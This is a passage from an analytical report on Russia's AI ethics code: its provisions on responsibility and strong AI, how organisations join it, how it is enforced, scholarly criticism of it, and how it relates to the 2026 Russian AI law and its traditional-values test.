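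One detailed rule could hardly suit both a triage tool and a train brake, and the preamble allows industry or local documents to make the provisions more specific for particular groups of AI actors. But the criticism still applies where no such document exists, because developers and operators then decide for themselves what is reasonable. An assessor can at least ask for a written reason for each important decision that nobody can cancel.

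Provision 3.2 is firmer, saying that AI actors must not hand over the power of "responsible moral choice" to an AI system or delegate responsibility for the consequences of its decisions. A human must always answer for all the consequences, although according to the text in brackets this "human" can be a company. So a hospital can't defend itself by blaming the algorithm. The AI Alliance accidentally ran this duty together with the next recommendation in the first English translation, which makes both hard to understand.

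The code does not define moral choice. Estimating a patient's risk of cardiac arrest looks like a prediction, while deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed is clearly a moral choice. A hospital that let a risk-prediction tool assign the bed automatically would probably breach 3.2. The case is less clear if doctors wrote the rule in advance and the tool only applied it. Arguably the doctors made the choice, provided they understood the rule and someone could depart from it in a case they had not foreseen. A nurse who has five seconds to approve each ranking is formally able to depart from the rule but cannot do so in practice.

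### Dividing responsibility for an error

Under provision 2.2, responsibility must correspond to the nature, degree and size of the possible damage. It must also reflect each AI actor's role and its "possible and real" influence on the harm. The word "possible" extends responsibility to people who could have prevented the harm but did nothing.

Suppose the triage tool rates a woman with an unusual heart attack as non-urgent, and she dies after waiting four hours. An investigation finds the following:

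| AI actor | What it did | What it could have done | Most relevant provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Sold records with few heart attacks in women, without mentioning the gap | Disclosed the gap | 2.2 |
| Developer | Trained the tool on these records and checked only its average accuracy | Tested the results for women separately and warned the hospital | 1.5, 2.3, 2.6 |
| Hospital | Dropped a check by nurses that the developer's instructions required | Kept the check | 3.1, 4.1 |

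The supplier, the developer and the hospital all contributed. The supplier's influence was probably the smallest, because the developer could have examined the records before using them. The developer was best placed to discover the weakness, and the hospital had the last chance to catch the error. Provision 2.2 also gives an assessor a reason not to put most of the blame on the nurse on duty, who had little time and no warning.

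The code does not specify how these judgements determine each party's share of the compensation. If a court awarded the family 10 million roubles, the supplier, developer and hospital could pay 1, 4 and 5 million respectively, or 1, 6 and 3 million, and either split would fit 2.2. The law, not the code, determines whether the family could claim the whole sum from the hospital and who pays if the developer has gone bankrupt.

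The Code is harder to apply when everyone followed every provision and the tool still made a fatal error. Under provision 3.2, someone must answer for the error, but the provision does not specify who. It only recommends that AI actors take all measures to determine each participant's responsibility, taking into account their roles and the stage of the life cycle. The best evidence that they did this would be a contract, signed before the tool went into use, that covers errors for which nobody is at fault.

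### What the code asks about strong AI

Provision 2.9 is the only one about strong AI, meaning AI of general rather than task-specific ability. Its title refers to the control of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and uses the improved version to improve itself further, but its text never mentions self-improvement. The text has two sentences, one addressed to AI actors and one about the state.

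The code recommends that AI actors cooperate in identifying and checking information about the ways and forms of creating "so-called universal ('strong')" systems, and in preventing the threats that such systems may pose. If a laboratory reported a training method that produced unusually general abilities, for example, other developers could pool what they knew about it and check whether the report was true. A company that followed such reports but shared nothing would not be cooperating. The code does not name any of the threats, so AI actors have to decide which ones to work on.

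The other sentence says that the question of using strong AI technologies must be under the control of the state. It gives AI actors nothing specific to do, names no authority, and creates no licence or duty to report. A company that hid a strong system from the authorities would be acting against the spirit of the sentence, but it is hard to identify a specific instruction it would have broken. Any rules on such systems in the 2026 AI law would take precedence.

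State control under 2.9 expressly applies to the use of strong AI, not its development, so a laboratory could train a strong system without needing permission under that provision. If the laboratory then had the system write the training code for its own successor, that would arguably be a use of strong AI, even if no customer ever had access to it. It would also be the situation that the title of 2.9 describes. A title can't create a duty by itself, but this one supports applying the state control requirement to use inside a laboratory. A self-improving system without general abilities would match the title but not the text.

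The drafters may have left out development because the state wanted strong AI. The 2019 strategy lists creating strong AI among the purposes of its "prospective" AI methods. Some of the companies behind the code also had an interest in strong AI. Dubrovsky (2021), a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, credited Sberbank with the leading role in organising a Russian research programme on general AI. Neither fact proves why the drafters chose the word "use".

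The two English versions change the provision in different ways:

| Russian original | First English translation | International English edition |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and check *information about* ways of creating strong AI | Identify and check the methods themselves | Same as the Russian |
| "So-called" universal systems | Leaves out "so-called" | Same as the Russian |
| "Strong" | "Strong" | "General" |
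| Threats from strong systems | Threats that "AIS" (AI systems) carry | Same as the Russian |

The most important difference is that the first translation leaves out "information about", so a reader could conclude that the code recommends testing methods of building strong AI, when it only recommends checking what people know about them. The translation also leaves out "so-called", which hints that the drafters were not entirely comfortable with the term. In the international edition, "general" could make readers think of general-purpose AI, a label that people also apply to ordinary chatbots.

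### Finding a definition of strong AI

The code does not define strong AI either, so provision 1.2 of Section 2 again points to the National AI Strategy. The strategy's 2019 text uses the same two Russian words for it, *universalny* and *silny*, as the code's Russian text. It does not list strong AI among its definitions, but a later paragraph describes it as AI that can solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions, as a person can. The strategy contrasts this with "weak" AI, which can solve only highly specialised problems.

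This description leaves a lot of room for disagreement. A chatbot that writes contracts, translates poetry and corrects computer code is clearly not limited to one specialised problem, but people disagree about whether it thinks. Some signatories used the term "strong AI" loosely from the start. When the code was signed, ITMO University announced it was already working on strong AI that could solve complex creative tasks previously reserved for people. If solving such tasks were enough to make a system strong AI, the use of image generators would be a matter for state control, which the drafters probably did not intend.

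In February 2024, Putin signed a decree with about 40 pages of amendments to the strategy, TASS reported. The amendments added definitions, including one of "strong artificial intelligence", according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024). That definition now applies to 2.9, so an assessor should use it instead of the 2019 description. The international edition doesn't refer to the strategy, so its signatories can't rely on the new definition in the same way.

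The Commission has published little that would help with the rest of the provision. The Alliance for AI's White Paper answers 42 questions, including whom a driverless car should spare in a crash and whether an AI should apologise publicly for offending someone, but none is about strong AI or self-improvement. For now, an assessor can mainly check whether a developer shares information about routes to strong AI with others, and what they have done together to prevent the threats the developer has identified.

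## Joining the code and being held to it

An organisation can follow the code without signing it. Signing makes the promise public and adds a few organisational tasks, most of them listed in Section 2 of the code.

### The steps in order

1. The organisation applies to the Commission. It can fill in a form on the AI Alliance's site for the code and sign it electronically.
2. The Commission considers the application and enters the new signatory in a public online register.
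3. The signatory names an ethics officer, at once if possible or else within two months. The officer is responsible for carrying out the code and acts as the contact for ethical questions.
4. The signatory can also have an internal ethics commission, which discusses difficult or controversial cases.
5. It can seek voluntary certification under provision 2.8 of Section I.
6. It can contribute to a public collection of best and worst practices in dealing with ethical problems.

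An organisation counts as a signatory once it is in the register, even if it has not yet appointed anyone or changed anything. The code sets no test for joining and gives the Commission no grounds for refusing an applicant.

The code's requirement to appoint an ethics officer is weak. In the AI Alliance's first English translation, one passage has AI actors "appoint" officers, but the sentence that sets the deadline only encourages them to do so "whenever possible". The code doesn't require the officer to be independent or senior, so a company could appoint its sales director. An assessor can ask for the officer's name, the date of the appointment and an example of a decision the officer changed.

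Provision 2.8 lets AI actors certify their technologies against Russian law and the code. It also lets them create their own certification and labelling schemes, so a label means little unless the reader knows who issued it and what they tested. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) describes one existing scheme, Intellimetrics, the first voluntary Russian AI certification system to cover several industries. It uses national technical standards to check that an algorithm performs as advertised in a particular setting. This check is useful, but a hospital triage tool could pass even if the nurses never had time to overrule it.

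The collection of practices could put some pressure on signatories, since it may include the worst practices as well as the best. But the code only says that AI actors "may" create the collection, lets the professional community set the selection criteria, and does not call for naming the companies involved.

### No audits or penalties

The code provides for no audits of signatories, no penalties for breaking it and no way to expel anyone. Members of the public can report unethical uses of AI through a form on the AI Alliance's site. The Commission promises to review and reply to each message, but the code gives it no power to order a signatory to do anything. The AI Alliance has rewarded good conduct at AI ethics award ceremonies since 2023.

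The code's only material incentive is in provision 2.1 of Section 2, under which joining the code and following it "may be taken into account" when someone provides support measures or deals with an AI actor. A ministry could therefore prefer signatories when it awards grants, and a bank could prefer them as suppliers, but neither has to. The provision covers both joining and following the code, so a ministry that only looks up applicants in the register has not checked whether they follow it.

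Contracts offer a firmer way to hold AI actors to the code. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, note that AI actors can use the code's provisions in their internal rules and in their terms for working with others. If a hospital's contract required the supplier of its triage tool to keep logs as provision 3.1 suggests, the hospital could presumably sue over missing logs. But it would be enforcing the contract rather than the code, and a patient who was not a party to the contract might gain nothing.

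### What signatories do for the industry

Several provisions call for AI actors to help the Russian AI industry, in addition to behaving well themselves. The firmest is 4.2, which uses "must" in the Russian text. It requires AI actors to encourage the design, introduction and development of safe and ethical AI, taking national priorities into account. It sets no minimum, so almost any effort would satisfy it.

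Provision 5.2 recommends following the profession's accepted practices, keeping up the skills needed to work safely with AI, and helping others in the field improve theirs, including through courses on AI ethics. Provision 5.3 recommends that developers tell one another about critical vulnerabilities, make data (including labelled data) more widely available, and make their systems compatible where they can. They should also help to build a national school of AI development, with public repositories of software libraries and models, Russian development tools and open frameworks, and help to attract money from Russian private investors, venture funds and private equity funds.

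Some of this benefits the public directly. If one hospital supplier discovers that a certain kind of scanner image can fool diagnostic systems, telling rival suppliers makes the patients diagnosed with their systems safer. But attracting Russian investors is industrial policy, so an assessor who wants to know whether a system is safe can reasonably set it aside.

Both provisions come under a heading that puts the interests of developing AI above those of competition. A laboratory that delays a release to run more tests would find better support in the provisions on risk and precaution, because the heading does not put safety above competition. Companies could not use the heading to justify fixing prices, because provision 1.3 requires them to obey the law. The rest of the text is more favorable to competition. Provision 5.1 is meant to maintain fair competition, and the collection of practices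 is meant to keep competition healthy.

The national school has had mixed results. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open model, and that models from T-Bank and MTS AI are also based on Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers describe the model's architecture as modelled on that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

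### The Commission and its register

The Commission began work in 2022. Its chairman is Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, the state-controlled bank also known as Sber. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's site listed 23 Commission members, including people from Yandex, MTS, the mobile operator Beeline, several universities, the government's Analytical Center and the AI Alliance itself. None was listed as representing consumers or patients.

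The register has grown quickly, from about 30 organisations in late 2021 to more than 200 by the autumn of 2023 and more than 400 by July 2024. Another 423 joined at once at a technology congress later in 2024. The total passed 900 in 2025 and stood at 1,294 in April 2026, so about a third of all signatories joined at that congress.

Buryaga and colleagues give a lower count from April 2025: 335 businesses, 21 government bodies and 50 international participants, or 406 in total. They may have left out universities and other groups, or used an old list, but they don't explain the difference.

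Even an exact count of signatories would measure only how many organisations have promised to follow the code, not how many do. It would also give a small consultancy the same weight as Sberbank, whose decisions affect millions of people.

One of the Commission's working groups develops criteria for measuring compliance and assesses signatories against them. The AI Alliance's site links to documents from this group but does not display results for any signatory. Neznamov, a Sberbank manager, is a member of the group, so it would not be fully independent if it assessed Sberbank. For now, anyone assessing an organisation can treat its place in the register as evidence that it accepts the standard, but needs other evidence that it meets the standard.

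### Is the code a gift to the companies?

The main scholarly criticism comes from Papyshev and Yarime (2022), in *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*. They interviewed 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics in Russia and concluded that large technology companies had strongly influenced the country's approach to AI. In their account, the companies saw a chance to avoid oversight and got concrete regulatory measures removed from the policy, leaving mostly self-regulation through ethical principles that nobody can enforce.

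Papyshev and Yarime call this a "regulatory gift" from the government to the industry. They argue that it was deliberate rather than a case of simple corruption or carelessness. In their account, the government believed that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public, and it wanted to protect the Russian IT sector from sanctions. The danger is ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical commitments to look responsible without changing what it does.

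Neznamov and two Sberbank colleagues defend soft law, arguing that Russia is building a hybrid system in which ethical rules work alongside statutes and technical standards. For example, companies testing AI under special legal regimes must insure their liability for harm to people's lives, health or property, and medical software must be registered with the state. Neznamov and colleagues also cite surveys from 2021 and 2023 in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% to 22%. This suggests that developers are fairly content, but it isn't evidence of how well the people affected by AI are protected.

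Buryaga and colleagues argue in more detail that soft law lets the government set a general direction while organisations work out their own rules, and that it avoids fixing rigid requirements before anyone understands the technology well. Ethical principles can later become binding. Since 2023, for instance, Russian law has required online services to disclose their use of recommendation algorithms, although it is unclear whether the code contributed to this requirement.

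The code's text supports much of the criticism. An association of large companies runs the secretariat, breaches have no formal consequences, and provision 5.3 promotes Russian tools and investors. But some of the rules would be quite strict if anyone enforced them, such as the one that a human must always be responsible for the consequences of a system's decisions. A company that only wanted to look good might have preferred vaguer rules, although strict ones are easy to accept when nobody checks compliance.

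The code's defenders are right that general principles can lead to more specific rules, and the Commission has issued recommendations on several subjects. But learning from soft law requires someone to find out whether companies follow it. Without published assessments, neither the government nor the public can tell which principles work voluntarily and which need a statute. This seems the weakest point in the case for the code, and the Commission could partly fix it without new legislation.

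### The 2026 AI law

The government's approach seemed about to change in March 2026, when a draft law on AI systems in general was published for consultation. The draft covered individuals' rights and companies' duties. According to the law firm KKMP, it listed separate duties for model developers, system operators, service owners and users.

Lawyers, businesses and organisations close to the government heavily criticised the draft. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation was among the critics. In June a much narrower bill replaced the draft. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the new bill on 8 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July.

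Concrete duties again disappeared before adoption, which may fit the pattern Papyshev and Yarime describe, but poor drafting is also a plausible explanation. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that different interest groups appeared to have drafted parts of the March text independently, and that the text gave government bodies wide new powers without resolving the sector's legal problems.

The law covers only "large foundation models". According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), such a model must perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above that of humans, serve as a basis for various kinds of software, suit many different tasks, and have at least 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

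The threshold is crude. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes and fits easily on a laptop. A specialised system can be far more dangerous and still fall outside the law. The triage tool discussed earlier would fall outside it at any size because it does only one job.

The law creates two statuses for models, "sovereign" and "national". Both require the developer to be a company under Russian control, to process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and to obtain confirmation that the model conforms to Russian law and traditional values. A Russian developer must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development and be able to reproduce the whole process. A national model can include foreign components with an open-source licence. A model built on Qwen could therefore become national but not sovereign.

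Developers of models with either status can receive state support. The government can also restrict certain uses to these models. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) predicts that this will mainly affect state information systems at first, but warns that the list of restricted uses could grow. Other models, including foreign ones, remain legal for other uses. The law offers a much clearer path to state support than the code, which says only that joining "may be taken into account", and the published criteria for the statuses do not include joining the code.

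### The test of traditional values

The rules for the values test were still a draft at the end of November 2026. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Digital Development plans for them to take effect on 1 March 2027. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would run the tests, and the federal government would pay for them. Developers would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, and give the laboratory unlimited access to the model's API. The laboratory would compare the model's answers with reference data, partly by using other neural networks as judges.

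Under the draft, the test questions would be updated and published no more than once a year. Outsiders could then see what the state counts as a traditional value. Developers could also train their models on the published questions, so a pass might show little about how a model answers other questions.

Only developers seeking one of the statuses have to take the test. It mainly checks a model's answers, so a pass is little evidence that the developer follows the code.

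### What the law takes over from the code

The 2026 law regulates fairly little of what the code covers. It does not apply to most specialised systems, and many of its requirements apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. The table compares the law with the code, using accounts of the law by Pepeliaev Group and sl.legal.

| Provision of the code | What the 2026 law covers | What remains for the code |
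|---|---|---|
| 1.1, human and traditional values | Conformity to traditional values, for sovereign and national models | Individual rights, and cultural values in all other systems |
| 2.2 and 3.2, responsibility | Liability for breaking the law itself, with no specific penalties yet | Sharing responsibility for harm, where other laws leave it open |
| 2.5, telling people they are dealing with AI | Tools that let users label AI-generated content | Telling people that they are talking to a machine |
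| 2.6, data | Use of copyright works to train sovereign and national models | Whether the data is representative and of good quality |
| 2.7, security | Security measures and technical documentation for sovereign and national models | Security of other systems, where no other law applies |

The rules in the table on labelling, training data and security take effect on 1 March 2027. Until then, the code applies to those matters unless an older law already governs them.

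Sometimes the law changes what a provision means without replacing it. Provision 2.6 requires AI actors to use datasets they have obtained lawfully. From March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models will be able to train them on copyrighted works without permission, if they obtained a copy legally or the work is freely available to the public. An assessor may then have to accept a dataset they would have objected to in 2026. The law also defines AI, and this definition now helps determine what the code means by the term.

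The provisions on discrimination, risk assessment, precaution and human supervision remain almost entirely intact. The accounts of the law also don't mention any specific rule on strong AI, although the power to reserve certain uses for approved models gives the state some of the control that provision 2.9 calls for.

The code probably still matters most on responsibility, because the final law does not divide liability among the participants in detail, as the March draft did. The law had left the question largely open when Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko quoted the code on human responsibility in September 2026. The State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) reports that the Duma's chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, said after the July vote that parliament must return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year. If parliament adds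 rules on who pays for harm, an assessor will have to apply those first and use the code's provisions 2.2 and 3.2 only for what the new rules leave out.
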